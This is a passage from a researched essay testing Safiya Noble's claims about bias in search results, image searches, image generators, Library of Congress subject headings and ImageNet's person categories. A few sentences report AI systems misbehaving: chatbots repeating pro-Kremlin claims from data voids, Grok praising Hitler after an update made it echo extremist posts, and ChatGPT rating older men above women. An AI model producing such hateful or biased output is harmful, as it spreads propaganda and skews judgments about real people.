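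There is better evidence on whether rankings can change minds in general. Noble cites Epstein and Ronald Robertson, who reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015). In the American experiments, participants read short biographies of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom most participants knew nothing about. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real web pages. Everyone could open the same pages, but one group saw pages favoring Julia Gillard first, another saw pages favoring Tony Abbott first, and a third saw a mixed order.

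Epstein and Robertson measured the percentage increase in the number of people who said they would vote for the candidate the ranking favored. In the largest American experiment, with 2,100 people, the increase was 37.1 percent. At that rate, if 50 people in 100 supported the candidate beforehand, about 69 would afterward. The effect was much smaller, around 10 percent, among undecided Indian voters during India's 2014 election. The Indian result is the better guide to ordinary life because those voters had other sources of information about the campaign.

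In 2017 Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the American experiment and got an increase of 39.0 percent. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced it to 22.1 percent, and a more detailed warning to 13.8 percent.

An independent team, Tim Draws and colleagues, got a different result in *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021). They gave people with mild opinions on five debated topics a balanced set of search results and varied only how strongly the order favored one side. The order did not affect how far opinions moved. Further analysis suggested that people move toward the view that most of the pages they read express. If so, the exact position of the council's site matters less than how many of the other links agreed with it, and several did on the page that NPR's reporters saw.

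In *Users Choose to Engage with More Partisan News than They Are Exposed to on Google Search* (2023), Robertson, Jon Green and colleagues used a browser extension to record the links Google showed volunteers and the links they followed during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. The sites people opened were less reliable than the sites Google showed them, and more partisan in the direction of their own politics. The team concluded that users' choices, more than Google's ranking, drove their contact with partisan and unreliable news.

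This is a serious problem for anyone who blames search engines for what the average user believes. It matters less for Noble's example, because the study averaged over everyday searches, most of which return plenty of respectable pages. Roof chose his search phrase, but if his results resembled the later ones, they included few good links.

The closest match to his situation is an experiment in which Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked some participants to search online before judging whether a recent article was true (*Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity*, 2024). Those who searched were more likely to believe the false articles than those who did not. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites.

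These experiments make it reasonable to believe that a one-sided page of results strengthened a false idea in Roof's mind, but they cannot show that he would have spared nine lives if Google had listed the FBI first. Enough people typed the phrase for Google to suggest it, and almost none of them killed anyone. Those other searchers matter more than Roof does for the maintenance claim. Nobody has counted how many of them came away believing in a hidden wave of Black violence, but if even a modest share did, the results helped to sustain a racist idea without any murder to draw attention to it.

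### What Google changed

Google still held to its 2004 position in December 2016, when a neo-Nazi page topped the results for a question about whether the Holocaust happened. A spokesperson told Fortune (2016) that the appearance of hate sites in results did not mean Google endorsed them, and suggested the company would change nothing. Eight days later, Google told Fortune that it had adjusted its algorithm to favor credible pages. It still preferred automated fixes to removing pages by hand. *Official*, Search Engine Land's report on the change, noted that the denial page still sometimes topped the results after the first fix.

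In April 2017 Google gave users a way to report offensive suggestions and answer boxes (Fortune (2017)). By the following year the results for Roof's phrase had also improved, according to the SPLC's *Dylann Roof murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018), though the SPLC was crediting its own campaign for the change. In December 2022 Google again faced an outcry over the word "Jew", this time for displaying a slur as its definition. Google blamed a dictionary it licensed, and blocked the entry, according to The Algemeiner's *'Our Apologies': Google Removes Antisemitic Trope As Definition for 'Jew' After Outcry* (2022).

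Google also began putting banners above some results to warn users that the results might be unreliable. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran, in three rounds, 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. In October 2023 only 301 queries, about one in 4,700, brought up a warning about low-quality results. By September 2024 none did. Average site quality had risen only from 0.782 to 0.792, on a scale where the worst sites score 0, so the team suspected that Google had dropped the warning.

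Even while the banners lasted, they appeared inconsistently. When the team repeated the 301 queries every few hours, the set that triggered a warning kept changing. Searches restricted to a single site never triggered one, even when the site was Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Using a model trained on Google's banners, Robertson and colleagues estimated that 29 to 58 times as many results pages should have carried a warning as did. This estimate covers low-quality results pages in general, including many about health and conspiracy theories, so it is not a count of hate sites.

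Chatbots that search the web can also fall into data voids. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), Maxim Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots about false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 5 percent of their answers and cited the network in 8 percent, often with a caution. They cited it mainly when answering narrow questions that reputable outlets had published little about. The claims were state propaganda rather than racist material, but the mechanism is the same.

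An AI company can also cause its own chatbot to produce hateful content. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts on the social network X. The company apologized and blamed a software update that had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. Plenty of better material was available, but xAI's instructions had steered Grok away from it.

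## Who appears in image results for occupations

Noble's book also reproduces Google's image results for "ugly" from January 2013, "beautiful" from December 2014 and "professor style" from September 2015. Noble was logged in to her own account for the last search, and she complained that the results did not include professors who look like her, though she is a professor herself ("so much for 'personalization'").

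Noble gave no figure to compare these pages with, so a reader can't tell whether Google showed a smaller share of Black women than universities employ or about the same share. From 2015 on, other researchers supplied such figures for occupations, using government counts of who works in them, but no equivalent count exists for a search term like "beautiful".

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose 40 percent of a country's veterinarians are women. Image results for veterinarians match that share if 40 of the first 100 pictures show women, and exaggerate the profession's male majority if only 25 do.

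Whether image results show too few women depends on the baseline. About half the population is female, so by that standard even 40 women in 100 pictures are too few. Suppose instead that the baseline is public opinion, and people guess that 25 percent of veterinarians are women. A page with 25 women would match that guess, and a page with 40 would correct it. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019), a study of occupational pictures on digital platforms, describes two of the competing standards: equal numbers of men and women, or numbers in proportion to the candidates from each group.

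Most researchers use the workforce as the baseline, which is convenient but takes its current makeup as given. If veterinary schools once turned women away, image results that match today's profession still show the effects of that policy to any girl who searches for "veterinarian". Those results would fit the encoding claim, but Google could also fairly say that they reflect the profession as it is. Comparing results with the workforce tests only whether the images are more lopsided than the jobs.

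### Counts of men and women

For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the first 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. Three paid workers labeled every picture as showing men, women, children or nobody. The team then dropped occupations whose pictures were hard to use. "Dishwasher" mostly returned machines, "baker" returned people named Baker, and many of the firefighters were dark silhouettes. That left 45 occupations to compare with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

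Women were somewhat underrepresented in the image results compared with their share of the jobs. For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, Kay and colleagues' model predicts that about 45 percent of the pictures show women, with a margin of error from 39 to 48 percent. The difference was much larger for some jobs. Women made up 11 percent of the people in pictures of chief executives but 27 percent of American chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015).

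Kay and colleagues also tested whether image results exaggerate stereotypes by making male-dominated jobs look more male than they are and female-dominated jobs look more female. They found some evidence of this, but it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Such exaggeration would add to the general shortage of women in the pictures for male-dominated jobs and roughly cancel it out for female-dominated ones.

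Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018), a larger study covering 105 jobs and more than 10,000 images, suggests that image results understate how segregated jobs are by sex. HR Dive reported that one sex held at least 80 percent of the positions in 38 percent of the jobs, but made up at least 80 percent of the people shown in only 21 percent of the image searches. The study also found that men were 60 percent of the people shown but 54 percent of the workers in those jobs, and that women tended to appear lower on the page. It is therefore fairly well established that image results show too few women, but not that they make jobs look more segregated than they are.

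Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, repeated the comparison using 2020 workforce figures and added race. In a field where 50 percent of workers were women, 42 percent of the people pictured were women. They found little improvement since Kay's study, and 42 percent is within Kay's margin of error, so it doesn't show a decline either. In an occupation where 22 percent of workers were people of color, their share of the American workforce, 16 percent of the people pictured were people of color. This is the closest anyone has come to the number missing from Noble's "professor style" page, though it averages over many occupations and groups all people of color together.

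Counts also don't measure how the pictures portray people. Kay and colleagues noticed that many of the women in the results for "construction worker" were sexualized caricatures who almost certainly didn't work in construction. When they asked paid raters to judge pictures from every occupation, the raters found people of a job's majority sex slightly more professional and less inappropriate. The raters may have been judging by their own stereotypes, or the pictures of the minority sex may really have been worse. If the pictures were worse, a page could have the right number of women and still do representational harm, which is harm from how a group is shown.

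All these researchers picked their own search terms. Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions in Pixels*, criticize the field for relying on hand-picked searches such as "doctor" and "engineer", and instead audited searches that people really make. The criticism is fair, because a skewed page for "chief executive" matters less if hardly anyone looks at it.

### The word "person" in different countries

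There is evidence that the skew in image results follows the inequality in society, which strengthens Noble's complaint. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" through servers in 37 countries, translating the word into each country's main language. They compared the share of men in the first 100 pictures with a World Economic Forum index that covers women's pay, schooling, health and political power. The baseline is the population, about half of which is female.

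Countries with more gender inequality had more men in the pictures. The correlation was 0.47, and it was 0.50 when another assistant repeated the exercise in 52 countries three months later. A correlation of 0.50 means the inequality index accounts for about a quarter of the variation among countries. In the second round, about 90 percent of the pictures showed men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with half in Iceland and Finland and 30 percent in Belgium. Among the 30 countries in both rounds, the correlation between first and second scores was 0.60, so a single search is an unreliable measure of any one country.

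This pattern supports both the encoding claim and the mirror objection. A search engine that faithfully reflected each country's web would produce the same correlation. Neither Vlasceanu and Amodio nor Kay and colleagues separated the pictures available on the web from Google's selection among them.

Gender bias in image results seems to depend partly on the search engine. Ulloa and colleagues, in *Representativeness and face-ism* (2022), searched for "person" and "intelligent person" on Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex. They also measured how much of each picture the face took up, because pictures of men tend to show more face and less body. Of their 24 main comparisons, 13 went against women, 7 showed no significant difference and 4 went against men. Bing and Yandex were especially lopsided on neutral searches. The engines don't index exactly the same pages, but their results should have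 agreed more closely if all four simply reflected one society.

### Pictures compared with text

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) did a much larger study, *Online images amplify gender bias*. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, from "carpenter" to "neighbour", and paid 6,392 people to label the faces. They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), with 0 meaning equal numbers.

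For 685 occupations, the pictures could be compared with government figures. The average score was 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the pictures, which corresponds to about 54 percent men in the jobs and between 57 and 58 percent in the pictures. Women's share was therefore three or four percentage points lower in the pictures, a gap similar in size to what the smaller studies found.

The gap nearly disappears when public opinion is the baseline. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 2,500 people to rate, on the same scale, which sex they expected to belong to each category. On average, the pictures were only 0.025 more male than these expectations. The paper's summary describes women's underrepresentation as substantially worse in pictures than in public opinion, which seems too strong for a difference that small.

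The comparison with text needs more care. Guilbeault and colleagues used a word embedding, a model that places words near each other if they tend to occur together, and checked whether each category was closer to words like "she" or "he". Across the categories they could match, the average score was 0.03 in Google News text and 0.14 in Google's pictures. But the raw text scores ran only from −0.42 for "chairwoman" to 0.33 for "guy", and the team stretched them to fill the whole scale. Other ways of stretching them gave similar results, so the finding probably doesn't depend on this step.

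A simpler reason to expect images and text to differ is that text can leave out a person's sex. The sentence "the doctor administered the test" doesn't indicate whether the doctor is a man, but a photograph of the doctor usually does. Pictures would therefore contain more information about gender than text even if Google ranked them perfectly.

### Age

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and found that women looked younger than men on every platform. The US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. In production and service industries, women were the older group in every census year the researchers examined, but men looked older in Google's images.

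For celebrities, the team used true ages rather than ages judged from faces. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in the IMDb pictures and about 5 years younger in Google's, so makeup or photo filters can't explain the gap. The gap doesn't show that IMDb distorts anything, because accurate pictures of working actors would also show it if film producers prefer young actresses. The census comparison is better evidence of distortion, although it covers whole industries because the census doesn't publish age and sex together for single occupations.

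According to the paper's summary, the age gap is largest in jobs with higher status and earnings. But the correlations, though real, are only between 0.08 and 0.11, so a job's status is a very poor predictor of the size of the age gap in its pictures.

The same association appeared in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social categories more associated with men also tended to be associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. The team also had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names. According to Nature Asia, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, and when asked to judge the résumés, it rated older men above the women.

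### Image generators

A search engine can only show pictures that somebody has published, but an image generator makes new ones from a written prompt. The generator's makers can change who appears without waiting for the web to change, and some seem to have done so. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025) compares 100 pictures per job from each of three generators with the people who hold those jobs in American hospitals. The table gives the percentage of men.

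| Job | Real hospitals | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 73 | 100 | 96 | 68 |
| Chief financial officer | 65 | 100 | 84 | 42 |
| Chief medical officer | 86 | 100 | 91 | 53 |
| Chief nursing officer | 9 | 46 | 7 | 38 |
| All four jobs | 60 | 87 | 70 | 50 |

OpenAI's DALL-E showed a larger share of men than the real workforce has in every job, including nursing, which women dominate. Midjourney exaggerated the male majorities but showed about the real share of women in nursing. Google's Imagen came close to reality for chief executives, but it overcorrected for finance and medical chiefs and showed four times the real share of men among hospital nursing chiefs. Its images across the four jobs were almost exactly half men and half women. Imagen therefore came closest of the three to equal numbers, but it misrepresented the workforce in three of the four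 jobs.

The newest audit, Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), shows little sign of overcorrection on race. Google had faced an outcry in 2024 over a different kind of overcorrection, in Gemini's pictures of historical figures. Balestri tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as they stood in late January 2026. He gave each model four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic", and ran each 400 times, for 3,200 pictures in all. Software then classified the faces and measured skin tone, correcting for the warm lighting that these models tend to add.

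More than 96 percent of the people in both models' pictures were white. That doesn't match any plausible reference population, since most people in the world aren't white and the white share of the United States population is far below 96 percent. Gemini mostly produced women, while GPT mostly produced men, who also had lighter skin. Both companies have had time to change their models since January, so these figures may be out of date.

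### What the pictures do to viewers

Testing the maintenance claim requires evidence about the people who look at the pictures. Kay and colleagues asked participants what percentage of workers in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, they showed the participants eight pictures per job, with the share of women altered, and asked again immediately afterward. The pictures had a weight of about 7 percent in the second answer, so switching from all-male to all-female pictures would raise a person's estimate by about 7 percentage points.

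Real search results differ from the workforce by much less than that. For the invented veterinarians, a page with 25 percent women instead of 40 would lower a viewer's estimate by about one point. The typical shortfall Kay and colleagues found, 45 percent women instead of 50, would lower it by about a third of a point.

Guilbeault and colleagues found a similarly small effect in their 2024 paper. They had 423 Americans search Google. Participants in two groups each looked up 22 occupations, one group searching for pictures and the other for text in Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with men or women. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible), the picture group's ratings were 0.06 higher than the other two groups'. The text group did not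 differ from the control group.

This experiment also provides the only evidence of a lasting effect. Participants took a test of how quickly they paired men with science and women with the liberal arts, once immediately and again three days later. After three days, only the picture group still showed a stronger association than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive because psychologists dispute the test's reliability and the scores were less stable across the team's own studies. The difference between the picture and text groups on the first test was also not statistically significant.

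Vlasceanu and Amodio found much larger effects, but under conditions that made large effects more likely. They used jobs that most Americans have never heard of, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter), and showed participants mock results pages with either 90 percent men or equal numbers of men and women. Participants then chose between a man and a woman for the job, based on a photograph of each. Those who had seen the balanced page picked the woman about 25 percentage points more often. People have no existing idea of who makes wigs, so a page of pictures can easily give them one. The pictures had much less effect on Kay's participants, who already knew a good deal about jobs such as nursing and engineering.

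Participants already leaned toward men before they saw any pictures of these unfamiliar jobs. In the first experiment, the page with 90 percent men left this belief about where it was, while the balanced page reversed it. That is almost literally maintenance, since the skewed page kept an old assumption in place that a different page would have removed. (In a second experiment, a page with 90 percent men did make the belief more male.)

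The 2025 study of age also included an experiment with 459 participants, in which looking up pictures of occupations strengthened age-related gender bias in beliefs and hiring preferences. Metaxa and colleagues showed people results with different proportions of women and people of color. Both proportions affected how viewers saw a field and whether they felt they would belong in it. The viewers' own race and sex also affected their responses.

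None of these studies observed real job applications or hiring. The ChatGPT test comes closer, because an employer who used the chatbot to screen applicants could carry its bias toward older men into hiring decisions, but the test also used invented résumés.

Small effects might add up over years of searching, as Kay and colleagues suggest, but nobody has measured this, and their own data give some reason for doubt. Before seeing any altered pictures, participants already knew fairly well which jobs employ more women, and their estimates closely tracked the official figures. Years of skewed pictures had not erased that knowledge, although they could have shifted every estimate a little in the same direction without weakening the correlation.

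Users also help keep image results as they are. When Kay and colleagues asked people to pick one of eight pictures to illustrate a job in a business presentation, they tended to pick a person of the sex that dominates the job, even after the researchers allowed for how professional each picture looked. Participants also rated a page of results as better when it fitted the stereotype. A search engine that learns from its users' choices will therefore tend to keep showing male engineers, and people who copy those pictures onto their own websites increase the number it can find.

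## The Library of Congress heading "Illegal aliens"

In her fifth chapter, "The Future of Knowledge in the Public", Noble turns from Google to libraries. Public servants run the Library of Congress catalog, and it carries no advertising. If the catalog ranks people too, the profit motive can't fully explain what she found on Google. According to a summary of her argument in the Encyclopedia of Invisibility, search engines and libraries both treat whiteness as the standard because the people who build them share the biases of their society. One of her examples is "Illegal aliens", the Library's heading for books about people living in a country without legal permission.

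### How a subject heading works

A subject heading is a standard phrase that catalogers attach to a book to describe what it is about. Without one, a reader who wanted books on cars would have to search for "cars", "automobiles" and "motor vehicles" separately. Catalogers make one phrase official and turn the others into cross-references to it. A heading may also have a scope note, a sentence or two explaining which books belong under it.

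A division of the Library decides the wording of headings. Member libraries can submit proposals through a cooperative program, according to the Library of Congress website. The division publishes proposals on tentative lists and invites comments before approving them. These lists rarely cause much excitement, according to *LCSH, Transparency, and the Impact of Collective Action*, an account of the process written for librarians. The main test is literary warrant, which means a heading must describe a topic that published works cover, in the words those works and standard reference books use.

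A heading spreads because a town library that buys a book usually downloads a catalog record, headings included, that another library has already made. In Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016), Library spokeswoman Jennifer Gavin said that thousands of local libraries relied on the Library's resources. Changing the immigration headings meant revising about 6,900 records in the Library's own catalog. When the Library finally changed them, the National Library of New Zealand altered its records to match.

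### Earlier complaints

Librarians criticized the headings long before anyone complained about search engines. In 1971 the cataloger Sanford Berman published *Prejudices and Antipathies*, a book attacking the Library's headings for people. He objected to phrases such as "Jewish question" and "Yellow peril", which described a group as a problem for somebody else. In 2005 another librarian, Steven Knowlton, checked 225 headings that Berman wanted changed. The Library had adopted Berman's wording, or something very close, for 88 and had partly made the changes he wanted for 54 more.

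Classification raises a stricter version of this problem, because a book can have several subject headings but only one place on the shelf. The Library used to put works on gay and lesbian subjects in a class called "Abnormal sexual relations", which also covered sexual crimes. A group of gay activists within the American Library Association asked for a change, and in 1972 the Library created a separate class for homosexuality and the gay liberation movement. The old class, which involved no computers, is a very clear example of the encoding claim because the ranking was in its name.

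### From Dartmouth to Congress

The Library used "Aliens" for people who are not citizens of the country they live in, starting with its first printed list of headings, issued between 1910 and 1914. It added "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 and changed it to "Illegal aliens" in 1993.

A Dartmouth College student named Padilla kept coming across the phrase "illegal aliens" while doing research. She told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that a university should be free of "the racist phrases I heard growing up". She raised this with a student group that campaigned for immigrants' rights. In 2014, the students and Dartmouth's librarians asked the Library to adopt "Undocumented immigrants".

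The Library refused in February 2015. It later set out its reasons in a decision that Taylor (2016) reprinted in full. It argued that "undocumented immigrants" did not mean the same thing as "illegal aliens", because some of these people don't intend to stay and many have documents of some kind. It also pointed out that *Black's Law Dictionary* and other legal reference works used "illegal aliens". In January 2016, the American Library Association's council passed a resolution supporting the students' wording.

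Officials from several parts of the Library met the next month. They still disliked "undocumented immigrants", but they agreed that "illegal aliens" had become pejorative, and they decided to name the act of living somewhere without authorization instead of calling the person illegal. On March 22, 2016, the Library announced that two headings used together, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration", would replace the old one. It would also retire "Aliens", partly because readers could take the word to mean visitors from another planet. (Those did not get a heading of their own, "Extraterrestrial beings", until 2007.)

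Republicans in Congress objected at once. Representative Diane Black of Tennessee introduced a bill to make the Library keep the term. House appropriators, who control the Library's budget, added an instruction to keep headings that reflect the language of title 8 of the United States Code, which contains federal immigration law. On May 17 Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee tried to remove the instruction and lost 25 to 24.

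Tom Graves of Georgia, who wrote the provision, said the Library had overstepped and had privately admitted its error, according to PBS's *GOP reinstates usage of illegal alien in Library of Congress records*. The Library gave no public sign that it thought it had erred. Three days after the vote, it posted the proposed changes for comment, along with a public survey (infoDOCKET, 2016).

The House passed the provision in June, but the final law only required the Library to publish its process for changing headings and to let interested parties, including people in Congress, have a say. Some accounts, including The Conversation's *The bias hiding in your library*, say that the House overturned the decision, which makes its role sound more direct than it was. The same article notes that Congress had never before intervened over a heading. After the law passed, the Library put its plan on hold.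 In a July 2020 email quoted in American Libraries' *Conscientious Cataloging* (2020), it still said that it "must comply with the policies of Congress". Since no law ordered it to keep the phrase, this sounds more like caution toward the people who fund the Library than a legal duty.

### The replacement of 2021

Libraries could change the term in their own catalogs without waiting for the Library of Congress, and more than forty libraries and library systems did, according to the encyclopedia article *Illegal aliens (Library of Congress Subject Heading)*. The California State University libraries began displaying "Undocumented immigrants" in January 2020.

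On November 12, 2021, the Library of Congress announced that it would replace "Illegal aliens" after all, but with "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration" instead of the pair it had chosen in 2016. The Government Publishing Office, which catalogs federal documents, listed some of the results in *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”*. For example, the report *Estimating the legal status of foreign-born people* moved from "Illegal aliens—United States—Statistics" to both "Noncitizens—United States—Statistics" and "Illegal immigration—United States—Statistics".

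The new arrangement makes searching a little clumsier. A reader who wants books about people living in a country illegally has to combine two headings, and the results will also include any book about noncitizens in general that has a chapter on illegal immigration. But nobody has to learn the new terms to use the catalog. The Library of Congress made the same change to its headings for children's books, and that list has cross-references from both "Illegal aliens" and "Undocumented immigrants", the phrase the students asked for. A child who types either one still gets to the right books.

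The American Library Association welcomed the change. In its *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021), its president, Patty Wong, called the old headings "outdated and dehumanizing". Others thought the change did not go far enough. Book Riot's *Library of Congress Subject Heading Change Doesn’t Address the Real Issue* criticized the new terms, and some librarians complained that they were still dehumanizing. Bailund, Croll and colleagues, in *Options for LCSH Noncitizens/Illegal immigration*, a draft for the California State libraries, reported little enthusiasm among catalogers who work on bias in catalogs. Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun, by contrast, called the change "politically motivated" and "Orwellian" in a letter quoted in Daily Kos' *Ted Cruz throws fit over Library of Congress decision* (2021).

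### Whether either term was neutral

Opponents of the old heading argued that it demeaned the people it described. In a 2016 resolution, the library association called it "dehumanizing, offensive, inflammatory, and even a racial slur". Representative Loretta Sanchez of California told the House that the term had served to justify discrimination against migrants and minorities. Opponents also objected that the term was inaccurate, because a person can do something illegal but cannot be illegal. The Associated Press had accepted this point in 2013, when it told its journalists to use "illegal" only for actions.

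Defenders of the heading replied that federal law used the term, and that a library belonging to Congress should use the words Congress uses. They also thought that the new terms took a political side. Black wanted Washington to stop thinking up "the most politically correct ways to describe illegal immigrants", according to Latin Post's *Immigration News* (2016). The Federation for American Immigration Reform, which campaigns for lower immigration, accused the Library of "pandering to pro-amnesty groups" in a statement quoted in C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*.

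Federal law seems a weak reason for a catalog to keep the heading. The phrase does occur in title 8, though the basic legal term is "alien", but the heading also covered books about migrants in Italy or Malaysia, where American statutes have no special authority. The complaint about taking sides is stronger, because the request grew out of a campaign and, as Cruz and Braun pointed out, the Library approved the change in the year that the Biden administration told immigration agencies to drop the same language. But the Library had first decided on a change five years earlier, under a different president, and by 2016 the phrase had become a political marker, so keeping it would also have pleased one side.

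The Library's decisions on this heading show how much room literary warrant leaves for judgment. Literary warrant is the library's version of the mirror objection, that the catalog only repeats the words that authors use. In February 2015 the Library followed the law dictionaries and kept the heading. Thirteen months later it canceled the heading, giving more weight to the phrase's bad reputation and to institutions that had stopped using it. The published literature can't have changed much in that time, but the catalogers had changed their view of which sources should count.

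The heading therefore supports the encoding claim, at least for anyone who accepts that "illegal aliens" is disparaging. There is less evidence for the maintenance claim. Padilla's reaction is evidence of representational harm, but no one seems to have tested whether seeing the phrase in a catalog changes what readers think of immigrants, and most readers had surely heard it elsewhere.

Emily Drabinski, a former president of the American Library Association, has argued that library catalogs disguise their bias as technical objectivity, according to LLRX's *Classification as Colonization* (2025). The heading was in use for 34 years before the Dartmouth request, which fits her view, but many readers may have noticed it and not minded, or never looked at the headings.

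### What public control adds

The Library's reasons for changing its mind are public, with dates and the name of the division responsible, whereas people outside Google cannot read why its results for "black girls" changed. But Google's results changed soon after Noble's article, while the Library took seven years to act on the students' request. An open process also lets opponents object, and here they included the people who set the Library's budget.

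The Library acted much faster in the next dispute. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered the government to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and to restore Denali's former name, Mount McKinley. A list dated February 13 contained the Library's 45 proposed revisions to match. Comments closed on February 18, according to a notice reposted by CMS (2025), a blog for catalogers, and the changes took effect in March.

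The Library could say that it was following its usual rule. According to an article on Currier's blog, the Library's place names generally follow the US Board on Geographic Names, a federal body. This rule is procedurally neutral, and it gives whoever controls the board a say in the catalogs of thousands of libraries. In a letter posted on Stephen's Lighthouse, the library association's committee on subject headings protested that the changes rested on "political concerns" rather than literary warrant, since one of the names was less than a month old. Ten years earlier, the Library had used literary warrant against the students. The principle is useful, but people on both sides of these disputes tend to invoke it when it favors them.

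In April 2025 the Library paused most routine work on headings while its staff moved to a new computer system, so ordinary proposals had to wait, according to the Core Subject Analysis Committee's *Monthly list work paused* (2025). One outside proposal, to change "African American History Month" to "Black History Month", was on the Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH (May 2025)* (2025), which took comments until March 23, 2026.

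Other libraries can still refuse a heading. In 2025 the Program for Cooperative Cataloging, an association of libraries that share records, reminded its members that they did not have to use the Library's terms. In September 2026 the Library renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America" after another presidential order. Canada's national library promptly established its own heading under the old name and told its staff to use it, according to Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”* (2026). A library that does this has to keep correcting the records it copies, but it doesn't need anyone's permission, whereas someone who dislikes Google's ranking can't edit it, even for one town.

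The 2021 immigration headings still seem to be in use after the change of government. The Library of Congress (1986) record for noncitizen criminals, last revised in November 2021, lists "Alien criminals" only as an earlier form. But control of the Library is in dispute. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would let Congress, instead of the president, appoint the Librarian (Roll Call, *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power*, 2026). The dispute is relevant to Noble's hope for publicly run search engines, because a public owner answers to politicians as well as to readers.

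The Library is now testing software that helps catalogers choose headings. Its staff have turned some 20.3 million catalog records into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their text, according to Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026). When a new book has no headings, the program finds existing records with similar vectors and suggests their headings to the cataloger. The Library points out that, unlike a chatbot, the program can't invent a heading. But if catalogers have tended to put books about immigrants under crime, the program will suggest crime for the next one. Replacing an offensive term throughout the catalog won't correct that, because the headings involved may all be inoffensive. ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, also took its categories from earlier work, a database of English words called WordNet.

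## The person categories of ImageNet

Researchers at Princeton and Stanford introduced ImageNet in 2009 as a training set for teaching computers to recognize what is in a photograph. Fei-Fei Li, one of its creators, wanted to "map out the entire world of objects", but the dataset also included categories for people. Ten years later, Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published an essay and a website about these categories. ImageNet is also a main case in the "Classification" chapter of *Atlas of AI*.

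### How the researchers built it

ImageNet took its categories and their hierarchy from the nouns in WordNet, which psychologists and linguists at Princeton had been compiling by hand since 1985. WordNet puts synonyms such as "auto" and "car" in a single entry and arranges the entries from general to specific, so that a chair is a kind of seat and a seat is a kind of furniture.

To collect pictures, the ImageNet team entered each category into several image search engines, in several languages, and downloaded the results (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, *Towards Fairer Datasets*, 2019). Search engines at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about one result in ten showed the right thing. The team therefore hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Each worker saw a category's name, its definition and a page of candidate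 pictures, and clicked on every picture that fitted. If enough workers agreed on a picture, the team added it to the set. About 49,000 people from 167 countries did this work, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

The finished set had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. Crawford and Paglen, in *Excavating AI*, count 2,833 categories of people, while Yang and colleagues count 2,832. These categories held about 8 percent of the pictures.

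The low-paid workers who checked ImageNet's pictures did not choose the labels. A word such as "loser" came from WordNet, a search engine found pictures for it, and the workers only had to say whether each picture fitted. Ruiz (2019) therefore gives them too much of the blame by writing, in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, that their prejudices inevitably ended up in the system. The workers did make one kind of mistake, though. Yang and colleagues point out that people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a certain thing. With so many candidate pictures, a few were likely to get through for almost any word.

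### From "trumpeter" to "failure"

A trumpeter in a photograph is usually holding a trumpet, so the picture supports the label. Whether someone is a "debtor" is a fact that a bank could check, but it doesn't show in a face. ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, though academic rank doesn't show in a face either. No record could settle whether someone is a "failure", because that label is an opinion about the person's life.

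Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", a young woman lying on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac", and a pregnant woman asleep in an airplane seat under "snob". Other categories were racist or sexual slurs. The ImageNet team had tried to keep slurs out in 2009 by dropping entries marked as offensive or derogatory in WordNet's definitions. Some slurs got through, and even a perfect filter of this kind would have let "failure" through because it is an ordinary English word.

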